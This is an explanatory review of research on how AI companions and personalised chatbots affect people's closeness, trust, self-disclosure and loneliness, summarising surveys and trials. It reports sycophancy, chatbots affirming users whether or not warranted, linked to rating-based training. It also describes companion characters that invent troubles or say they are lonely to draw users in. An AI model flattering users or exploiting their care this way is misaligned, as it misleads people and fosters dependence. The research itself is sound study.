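# How personalised AI companions and media affect people's relationships, self-image and beliefs

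## What are personalised AI companions and media, and how are their effects studied?

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for company, emotional support or a relationship, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some companies sell apps for this purpose. Replika gives each user one companion to name and shape, while Character.AI offers a large range of characters, many of them written by other users. More often, people confide in a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that its maker built for many tasks. Someone might use the same chatbot to draft a cover letter and to ask about their failing marriage.

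Personalised media reach people through recommender systems, software that predicts how a person will respond to each item and orders a feed accordingly. AI now generates some of the items too. People don't confide in feeds as they might in chatbots, but both adjust to the individual and take up time that person might have spent on something else.

Worry about personalised AI companions and media began with ELIZA, a much cruder program published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Users credited it with understanding and concern, even when they knew how little it could do, and Weizenbaum became a lifelong critic of computerised therapy. Psychologists would call this a parasocial relationship, which is a one-sided bond with a figure that does not return it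 as a person would. The term originally described television audiences and their favourite presenters, so it fits chatbots a little awkwardly because they reply to the user.

### How a chatbot comes to fit one person

Personalisation means adapting a system's output to one person, using what the system has stored or inferred about them. Most chatbots do this without changing the underlying language model. The model bases its reply on all the text the software gives it, including a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. A system prompt that describes a character is called a persona prompt, and it can make the same model write like a dry, formal adviser or a devoted girlfriend called Mia.

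Most people keep the chatbot's default persona. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed people in the UK and found that about three quarters of weekly chatbot users never change the tone settings. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that among Americans who use chatbots for personal purposes or amusement, 28% have told the chatbot how to treat them and 16% have customised its personality.

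Memory also works through the system prompt. The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software has to supply information from earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, a model summarised each participant's conversations so far at the end of every day, and the software put that summary in the next day's system prompt, along with guidance on how to use it. If a participant in this group mentioned a quarrel with a brother on Monday, the chatbot could bring it up on Tuesday.

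For a second group, the chatbot received a user profile instead. These participants had filled in a long questionnaire on their personality, hobbies, life events and circumstances, and a model rewrote their answers as prose. For example, a score of four out of five on one item became "often stays on task". The chatbot received the same profile every day and no record of earlier conversations. Commercial assistants have similar profiles, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, and some can also draw on data from other apps.

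Training on people's ratings changes the model itself, usually for all users. People rate the model's replies, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its replies get higher predicted scores.

### Why ratings favour warmth and agreement

Someone who rates an AI's reply sees one exchange and judges it immediately. This favours replies that take the user's side and sound glad to hear from them, and the ratings don't measure whether the advice still seemed sound a month later. The likely result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not this is warranted.

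The best evidence that quick ratings mislead comes from a four-week trial in the UK. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning AI that shows personality and simulated feeling and acts as if it were bonding with the user. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to make the model warmer or colder. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, so ratings from the first day alone would have badly overestimated how much people go on enjoying warmth. Over the month, participants found the warmer versions no more helpful.

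Kirk and colleagues suggest that this short horizon "may explain" why current models are so sociable and sycophantic. They are right to hedge, because their trial varied warmth, not agreement, and did not train any model on ratings. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That rise fits their explanation, but it would fit equally well if companies had decided that friendly products sell.

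### How many people use AI this way

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, whose make-up matched the UK census. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of these users (68%) had turned to general-purpose assistants, and only 5% to products designed for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that employs several of the researchers, has published the same headline figures, but these come from the same participants and so don't independently confirm the findings. People who sign up for a month of talking to a chatbot may also be keener on chatbots than others of the same age and region.

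Two 2026 US surveys recorded largely similar behaviour but differed in what they counted as companion use. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that in February 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, Elon University classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". This group included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusement, selected by two thirds of the group. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. These are roughly 10% and 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's figures.

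Age matters a great deal: 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, against 2% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). (Teenagers are a separate case, with their own surveys.)

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had used an AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, at least once. Nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice. The 20% figure may overstate use among the public, because the sample came from an online research panel that evidently leans towards people at ease with technology. Of the panel, 93% had used a chatbot, while a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC put that share at 58% of the public. In the Pew Research Center survey, only 3% of US adults used Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Enock and Margetts also found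 that 31% of weekly chatbot users seek personal or emotional support at least occasionally. That finding probably generalises better, since it concerns people who already use the technology.

Counts of messages give a much smaller number. Researchers who sorted over a million ChatGPT conversations put 1.9% of messages under relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These shares don't show how many people use ChatGPT in these ways, because someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one about a divorce adds very little to the 1.9%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, looked at both conversation topics and the number of people who use AI socially in a group of active ChatGPT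 users. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversation topics, yet only a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even a small percentage represents a large number of conversations.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 11% of messages as "expressing", as opposed to asking or doing. This larger figure doesn't measure emotional support either. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines the category as voicing views or feelings without seeking information or action, so a message asking how to apologise to a friend counts as "asking".

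### What researchers look for

Much of the research starts from self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal facts, experiences or feelings. It is one of the main ways people grow closer to each other. In the Elon University survey, 39% of companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people. The percentage doesn't measure whether this is a relief for users or a habit that keeps them from confiding the same things in friends.

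One feared harm is social displacement, in which people give a technology time they would have spent with others, or turn to it for needs that other people would have met. Another is emotional dependence, which means needing an AI for comfort or being distressed when it is unavailable. Neither heavy use nor enjoyment is enough to establish dependence. Psychologists who study addiction separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may still want cigarettes they no longer enjoy. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues measured how engaging people found the AI separately from how sad they felt when conversations ended.

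Other studies look at people's beliefs, including their self-concept, which is the set of beliefs a person holds about who they are. A chatbot that comments on someone's character every day might change their self-concept. Studies also look at delusional spiralling, in which a person becomes more confident in a false belief over long chatbot conversations.

### What each kind of study can show

In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question many people once. This is useful for counting users and finding patterns, for instance that people who confide in AI are lonelier than people who don't. It cannot show whether the AI made them lonely, whether loneliness led them to confide in AI, or whether something else, such as a recent move to a new city, caused both.

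Panel studies measure the same people repeatedly over months or years. Researchers can compare each person with their earlier self and check whether a rise in AI use comes before a rise in loneliness. This comparison controls for stable differences between people, such as shyness, but an event such as a break-up could still change both AI use and loneliness at once.

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. It can only show how the conditions it compares differ. In the four-week trial, everyone talked to an AI, and researchers randomised how warm it was, whether the topics were personal or political, and whether it had access to past chats. If the warm and cold groups end the month equally lonely, warmth made no difference, but both versions might still have helped or harmed compared with no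 AI. To investigate this, Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had a single conversation. They did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised ones. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, but no group went without a chatbot, so some of that rise could come from growing used to the exercise.

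Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that give people a chatbot are also limited because they measure the effects on new users, who may differ from people who have used one for years. Deactivation experiments instead take the technology away from people who already rely on it. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The one-day group served as the comparison, and its members gave up a day rather than none so that they would be less likely to drop out or guess the answers the researchers hoped for.

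This design comes closest to measuring how AI affects everyday life. However, only people willing to abstain for $40 a week could join, and all participants knew how long they had to abstain. Abstaining also removes every use at once, and most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so a change in their social lives may have little to do with confiding in it.

### How to read an effect size and a loneliness scale

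Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results into a common unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. The effect size d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. A standardised β expresses an effect or association in the same unit. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in the two-week group was then less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect and 58% if the effect were 0.2.

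Studies don't all calculate d in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues divided the effect by the variation that remained after their statistical model had accounted for lasting differences between participants. This remaining variation is normally smaller than the full spread between people, so their d values are larger than the usual calculation would give.

Null results also need careful interpretation, because a trial can miss small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, and it could easily have missed one of 0.10. Kirk and colleagues had more participants and could draw a firmer conclusion. They estimated the effect of warm compared with cold AI on social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connectedness, at 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This narrow interval makes a large benefit or harm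 from warmth over one month very unlikely.

The loneliness measure in that trial was the eight-item UCLA scale. Respondents rate how often they feel, for example, left out or short of companionship, from "never" (1) to "often" (4), so totals run from 8 to 32. If the standard deviation is around 5 points, an effect of 0.10 is half a point, equivalent to every second person moving one answer by one step. The scale has no agreed cut-off for loneliness. It measures a feeling, which is separate from how many people someone sees, so the better studies also count social contacts.

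## Why do people bond with an AI, and how much does personalisation add?

Researchers have two main explanations for why people feel understood by a program, as ELIZA's users did. The explanations differ on whether a person has to sense, at some level, that someone is there.

One explanation is that social behaviour is largely habit. People return a greeting or answer a sympathetic question without working out what they are responding to. On this view, a chatbot that writes "that sounds hard" triggers a familiar social script, and the user follows it even if they would say, when asked, that software feels nothing.

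The alternative explanation is that people bond with an AI because they attribute a mind to it. Psychologists often divide this attribution into agency, the capacity to think, plan and remember, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and joy. Banks and Li (2026) tested the two explanations in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and each person talked for 15 minutes to a Replika companion called Jackie. Before the conversation, half read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and the other half read that Jackie was a program simulating social functions. If scripts alone explain the bond, the description should make no difference.

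People who had read that Jackie had a mind saw more potential for feeling in step with it, although both groups' average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The description did not affect whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Banks and Li suggest that feeling bonded to an AI may depend on seeing a mind in it, while feeling inspired by one may need only a script. With only 46 participants, this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. The description barely changed what people believed about Jackie. Of the 23 who had read that it had a mind, 12 later agreed that it was a warm, empathetic entity, compared with about nine expected if the description had no effect. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion, so the experiment concerns first impressions.

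At the start, participants rated AI's capacity for thinking at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, and its capacity for feeling at 2.3. Those who credited AI with more feeling later saw more potential for a bond with Jackie. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, similarly reports that people who see an AI as warm, sentient or emotionally intelligent tend to show more problematic use. Neither result shows which causes which, because a person who has grown fond of a chatbot has a reason to start believing that it feels something.

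People may also act on a belief they would deny holding. Banks and Li cite experiments in which people behaved as if a machine had a mind but, when asked, said it did not. If that is common, telling users that they are talking to software may have little effect. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, makes this argument about one-off "this is AI" notices. The script explanation leads to the same conclusion, since a person who responds out of habit is not relying on a false belief.

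### Self-disclosure and feeling understood

Scripts and mind attribution may explain why someone responds to a chatbot, but they are less useful for explaining why a bond would grow over weeks. The usual explanation for that growth is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They argued that people become close by telling each other about more topics in more detail (breadth) and about more private matters (depth). For example, two colleagues might start by discussing holiday plans and, a year later, talk about a parent's drinking.

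A chatbot can offer only half of this exchange, because it has no private life to reveal. Companion apps make up for this by inventing troubles and vulnerabilities for their characters. A general-purpose assistant mostly listens, and that may be enough. Psychologists call people who are unusually good at drawing out confidences "openers", and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a responsive, agreeable chatbot can play the same role.

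People also feel close to a listener who seems to understand what they disclose and to care about it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls this experience "feeling heard" and notes that psychologists had usually considered it possible only between humans. A chatbot has some practical advantages as a listener because it replies at any hour, rarely criticises, and doesn't turn the conversation to itself.

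### The dispute over attachment

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more narrowly than people do in everyday English, where anyone fond of a chatbot is attached to it. Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adult relationships. An attachment has four markers: a person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, is distressed by separation, turns to the figure for comfort when upset (a "safe haven") and draws enough security from the relationship to go out and attempt difficult things (a "secure base").

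De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that users of AI companions show all four. The evidence for closeness is fairly direct. In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, and some left it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users rated their companion as closer than a close friend, but not as close as a family member. Users also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. Many report turning to it for comfort. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. It includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university.

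De Freitas goes further and claims that AI companions are "hyper" attachment objects because they combine qualities that other attachments offer separately. A childhood blanket is always available but can't respond. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know the fan exists. A dog responds without judging but can't discuss a person's problems, and a friend who can discuss them isn't always available or willing. De Freitas credits AI companions with all of these qualities, but in a table of the author's own judgements. The survey results are also less dramatic than the label suggests. The bond ranks below family and its loss would cause less grief than the death of a pet, which makes it remarkably strong for a bond with an app but not for a relationship.

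How close people feel to an AI also varies by app. When ChatGPT users completed the same closeness ratings, they rated ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list. Most people who seek support from AI use general-purpose assistants, so the attachment account may describe a fairly small group of devoted companion-app users.

The most original part of the paper concerns users' care for the AI. People have a drive to look after others as well as to seek comfort, and a companion that says it is lonely may trigger both. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need help. De Freitas predicts that feeling responsible for an AI will draw people away from others, even after researchers account for how much comfort users get from the AI. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike much of the theory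 in this field.

Sceptics object partly to the loose use of the word "attachment". *Human-AI attachment*, a 2026 theory paper, describes researchers who want to keep the classic definition. For them, a person who feels close to an AI is attached to it only if they also seek it out when upset, suffer when separated from it and reliably find safety in it.

Relationship science poses a different challenge because its standard for a close relationship is mutual influence. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compared human–chatbot interactions with the definition and functions of a close relationship. They accept that a person and a chatbot can influence each other, talk often and about many things, and keep this up over time, and that the person can feel supported. But a chatbot has no needs of its own, so its user can't let it down, nurse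 it through an illness or earn its forgiveness.

This one-sidedness is a good reason not to call the bond a close relationship between equals, but a weaker reason not to call it attachment, since the classic definition allows for one-way support, such as a mother's support of her infant. The more important question is whether the AI acts as a secure base, giving people the confidence to take on harder things. An AI that soothes someone every evening could make them bolder the next morning, or it could make staying in more comfortable. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people take on harder things when they have an AI companion to fall back on, and compare that with the effect of a friend.

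Existing measures can't settle this question, because researchers use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of emotional dependence on AI. Three measured it as an emotional relationship, and the other five used questionnaires modelled on addiction. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 sets of empirical results as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep full search records, so these ratings are one informed reader's opinion.

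The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, described in the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, may miss the classic markers of attachment. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed the scale with 1,259 participants. It measures emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Someone could score highly on all three without the AI serving as a secure base. The editorial also says that users may not accept an equally capable assistant as the same companion. This counts in favour of the attachment view, because people attach to particular figures but could easily swap a mere tool.

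Attachment style is how a person tends to relate to others in general, for instance by worrying about rejection. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active companion users to examine how attachment style and age shape intimacy with an AI. Such research can show who is drawn to AI companions, but not that the AI has become an attachment figure, because anxious people may seek reassurance from many things they aren't attached to.

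Among devoted users of companion apps, there is reasonable evidence for the first three markers, though it depends heavily on self-reports. There is still little evidence for the fourth.

### Does being known make people feel closer?

Nearly every explanation for why people bond with an AI also gives a reason to expect personalisation to strengthen the bond. A chatbot that remembers a user's sister should seem more like a mind, encourage the user to disclose more personal things and appear to understand more. Companies and critics both tend to assume that personalisation has this effect. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is the most direct test of that assumption so far.

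The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with the daily memory summary, one with the questionnaire profile, or one that started afresh each day. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered a set topic, such as personal boundaries or an old hurt. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and drop-out was similar in each group. The analysis covers 992 of those who finished.

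After every session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. In the group without personalisation, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Closeness did not start higher or rise faster in the personalised groups. Average closeness over the study was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a profile. Participants in all three groups also found the chatbot more competent and useful over time.

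People noticed the tailoring. Both personalised groups rated the chatbot as much better informed about them and more attuned to them, with effects of 0.67 standard deviations for memory and 0.79 for the profile. But they did not feel closer to it, like it more, find it creepier or regret more of what they had shared.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether personalisation made people less critical. They asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and offered AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Participants with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those without one.

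The result rules out a large contribution from personalisation over five days, but not a modest one. Given the margin of error on the daily trend, memory could have added roughly a third of a point by the end. The longer trial by Kirk and colleagues had similar results. Access to past chats did not make the AI more appealing or change users' wellbeing, though it did lead users to see the AI as more of a friend than a tool.

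The researchers may also have weakened the effect of personalisation by telling the model to use what it knew about users subtly and never to say that it had a summary or a survey. A chatbot that openly used what it remembered, as a friend does when asking how a difficult phone call went, might have more effect.

### Where memory and profiles did matter

Personalisation did change a few things, including how much people revealed about themselves. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. This count rose by 0.16 a session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory, and the extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as any deeper, so they may have been sharing more without realising it. Akbulut and colleagues had not registered this analysis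 in advance and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the finding is exploratory. The difference in average counts, 3.34 against 3.04, was not quite statistically significant.

If this finding holds up, it does not fit well with social penetration theory. Closeness and disclosure rose together in every group, as the theory predicts, but the group that disclosed more did not feel closer. The extra disclosure was small, though, and may not have been enough to affect closeness.

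After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than people using the ordinary chatbot, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a profile on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone too soon, but this can't explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised chatbots had the same written instructions on how to tailor their replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this wording may be responsible. Both were also told to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, an instruction that does not appear in the published instructions for the ordinary chatbot. Willingness to take advice then grew in all groups, and by the fifth day the profile group had closed about half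 of its gap with the ordinary group.

Participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, a friend, an acquaintance or an expert for personal advice. By the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. In the group without personalisation, comfort with the chatbot was 0.62 points higher than with friends and 0.66 points higher than with experts, after adjusting for initial ratings. In the profile group, the gap with experts was 0.30 points smaller. The gap with friends was 0.25 points smaller, but this difference fell just short of significance. The memory group did not differ reliably from the group without personalisation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, comfort with human advisers held steady in the profile group but fell in the other two groups.

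They suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of facts seems obviously mechanical, while one that picks up yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so competes with people. The trial's other results give this explanation little support. If memory made the chatbot seem more human, one would expect people to feel closer to it or find it friendlier, but they didn't. The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so it is unclear whether the AI caused the fall in comfort. Spending five days thinking about boundaries and old grievances might by itself have made people warier of asking a friend for advice.

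### What a paid week can't test

By the fifth session, the chatbot with memory could draw on four earlier conversations. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for two years has had hundreds with it, and has forgotten some of what they said. The value of that history may grow slowly, and part of it may come from users' reluctance to start again with a system that has no record of them. This study was too short to detect either effect.

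Participants earned $20 an hour, plus a bonus for completing every session, so they came back whether or not they wanted to. In ordinary life, a chatbot's memory might make people return more often, and the extra contact alone could increase closeness. That may be memory's most important effect, but this trial could not detect it. Researchers also chose the topics and the times, so nobody turned to the chatbot because of a row with their partner, which is the kind of moment when bonds form, according to attachment theory.

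The set topics also make the rise in closeness harder to interpret. In the order the researchers list them, they move from the ingredients of a healthy relationship on the first day to a painful memory on the fourth and a dreaded conversation on the fifth, so some of the growing depth may have come from the order of the topics.

Finally, the trial tested only personalisation through information placed in the prompt, and the model was told not to guess at anything the user hadn't stated. Commercial systems may infer much more. Developers can also adjust the model itself to one person's preferences, and Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which users preferred this to tailoring through the prompt.

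### The appeal of an AI that agrees

Tailoring an AI's opinions to the user seems to have a clearer effect than giving it facts about them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes about a contested topic, such as space exploration, higher taxes on the rich or experiments on animals. The researchers first measured each participant's views and personality, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

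People rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent and warm, and were more satisfied with it. The standardised β of shared opinion on trust was 0.22. The model's side was chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to more trusting people happening to favour one side of a question.

Matching the model's personality to the user's did not help. Earlier work by Nass and Lee had suggested that people prefer computers with personalities like their own, but in this study introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Both groups responded about equally well to the extroverted model. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introverted user and an introverted model may struggle to keep a conversation going, or that people have grown used to outgoing chatbots.

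Participants each rated one short conversation, and none chose between an agreeable model and a disagreeable one. Trust also differs from closeness, and an opinion about space exploration is very different from an opinion about one's marriage. Participants rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, although the disagreeing model changed their minds more, which suggests that people are poor judges of what influences them. Researchers have found only a small benefit from tailoring political arguments to the individual, so an AI's knowledge of its user may also add less to political persuasion than one might expect.

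In commercial products, it is hard to separate how much a chatbot knows about someone from how much it agrees with them. A system that stores the name of someone's dog can also store their politics and their side of a family quarrel, and a model trained to please can use all of this to agree with them. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that personalisation and sycophancy strengthen each other, but their trial did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

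## Do AI companions make people less lonely?

Someone can feel close to a chatbot, or trust it, and still be lonely. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and what they want, and pleasant chats with a chatbot may or may not narrow that gap. The published results look contradictory. In one set of experiments, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. In a two-week trial, a companion did no better than a one-sentence diary, and in a year-long survey, people who turned to chatbots more went on to feel more isolated.

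Studies disagree mostly because they measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different alternatives. Talking to a companion relieves loneliness for a while, but the longer trials have not found that this relief builds up. There is weaker evidence that turning to chatbots for company makes people slightly lonelier over several months.

### Relief within minutes

The best-known evidence in favour of companions is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023 the researchers built a talkative companion called Jessie on a GPT-3 model and recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. Before and after, everyone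 rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

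The chatbot and the human partner lowered loneliness by almost the same amount (d = 0.25 and 0.24). This result is the source of the often repeated claim that a companion works as well as a person, but the experiment is not enough to support it. With about 50 people in each group, a real difference in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The human partner was also an anonymous stranger doing the same paid task, who is easier to match than a friend. Even YouTube produced nearly half the chatbot's drop in loneliness, though De Freitas and colleagues treat it as ineffective because its effect fell just short of significance.

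Their later experiments were larger and more convincing. In one, 1,381 people talked to either a caring companion, a businesslike assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a tool that would only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the tool. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the difference must come from how they behaved.

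Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, and the companion scored 71 out of 100 while the assistant scored 25. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. That fits theories that people bond with listeners who seem to understand them. But participants rated the chatbot and their loneliness in the same sitting, so someone whose mood had improved for another reason might have rated the chatbot more highly.

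People who are asked how lonely they are both before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can fairly easily guess the answer researchers hope for, and may give it to be obliging. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, that asked about loneliness only after the conversation. People who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used the limited tool (d = 0.40). High expectations don't seem to explain the relief either, because participants in the 2023 experiment felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had predicted they would.

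### Why daily relief may not add up

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version, in which Jessie could remember earlier conversations. The analysis covers 314 people who talked to it for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only answered the loneliness questions once a day. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and then held steady for the other six, so the relief did not keep shrinking as the novelty wore off, at least within a week.

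The daily six-point drops in loneliness did not add up over the week. Seven of them would have come to more than 40 points, which is more than the average participant's entire score. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group, but by 1.4 points a day among people who had no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that both groups may have taken the daily questions as a sign that somebody cared.

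The researchers emphasise that people who had just talked to Jessie were less lonely than the control group, with a significant difference on four of the seven days. How people felt before their next session is a better indication of whether the benefit lasts. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before sessions, which was about the same as or worse than the control group's scores of 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Most of the relief had apparently gone by the following day.

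The claim in the paper's abstract that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" is accurate only in the sense that each session helped. Hermann, a marketing scholar whom Schoenberger interviewed about the research, more accurately describes the finding as evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a classmate

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weeks of daily contact would change how lonely people felt overall. The study recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when many people have left their friends behind and not yet made new ones. Each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

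The researchers used principles from relationship science to make Sam as supportive as possible, and told it to listen actively and show empathy. Students sent about eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was Sam or another student. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by around 9% among students with a human partner, and by around 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who kept the journal.

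Li says in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had expected the chatbot to be about as helpful as the other student. Talking to the chatbot did help in the short term. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students' negative mood fell right afterwards. This matches the week-long experiment, in which people felt better after each conversation but not from one day to the next.

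The results for human partners are harder to reconcile with the earlier work. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a stranger was no better than talking to a chatbot, while Li and colleagues found it clearly more effective. The most likely reason is that the stranger in the first study was an online worker who chatted for 15 minutes and had no further contact, while the stranger in the second was a fellow first-year student who was still there the next day, was going through the same upheaval and might become a friend. According to Metko, the share of students still in touch with their human partner in the week after the trial was more than double the share still using the chatbot.

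This means the trial can't show whether people are better than chatbots at conversation itself. Perhaps the students' texts to each other were no more comforting than Sam's, but gave them someone to look out for on campus. A university choosing between buying a chatbot and pairing up its new students doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

The finding that the chatbot and the journal had similar effects is less certain than the finding that the human partner helped more. With roughly 100 students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit from the chatbot. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model that is less capable than today's chatbots. A better model might give better support, but Sam was already very supportive and had only a limited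 effect, which suggests that the quality of its replies was not the main thing missing.

### Three weeks and four weeks

A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and those who stayed in the study did their assigned activity 6.6 days a week on average.

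Among the 155 participants who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. This suggests that using Replika for ten minutes a day neither makes people much less lonely nor quickly isolates them, but the groups were too small to rule out modest effects in either direction. Ten minutes a day is also not much time, and the participants had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion.

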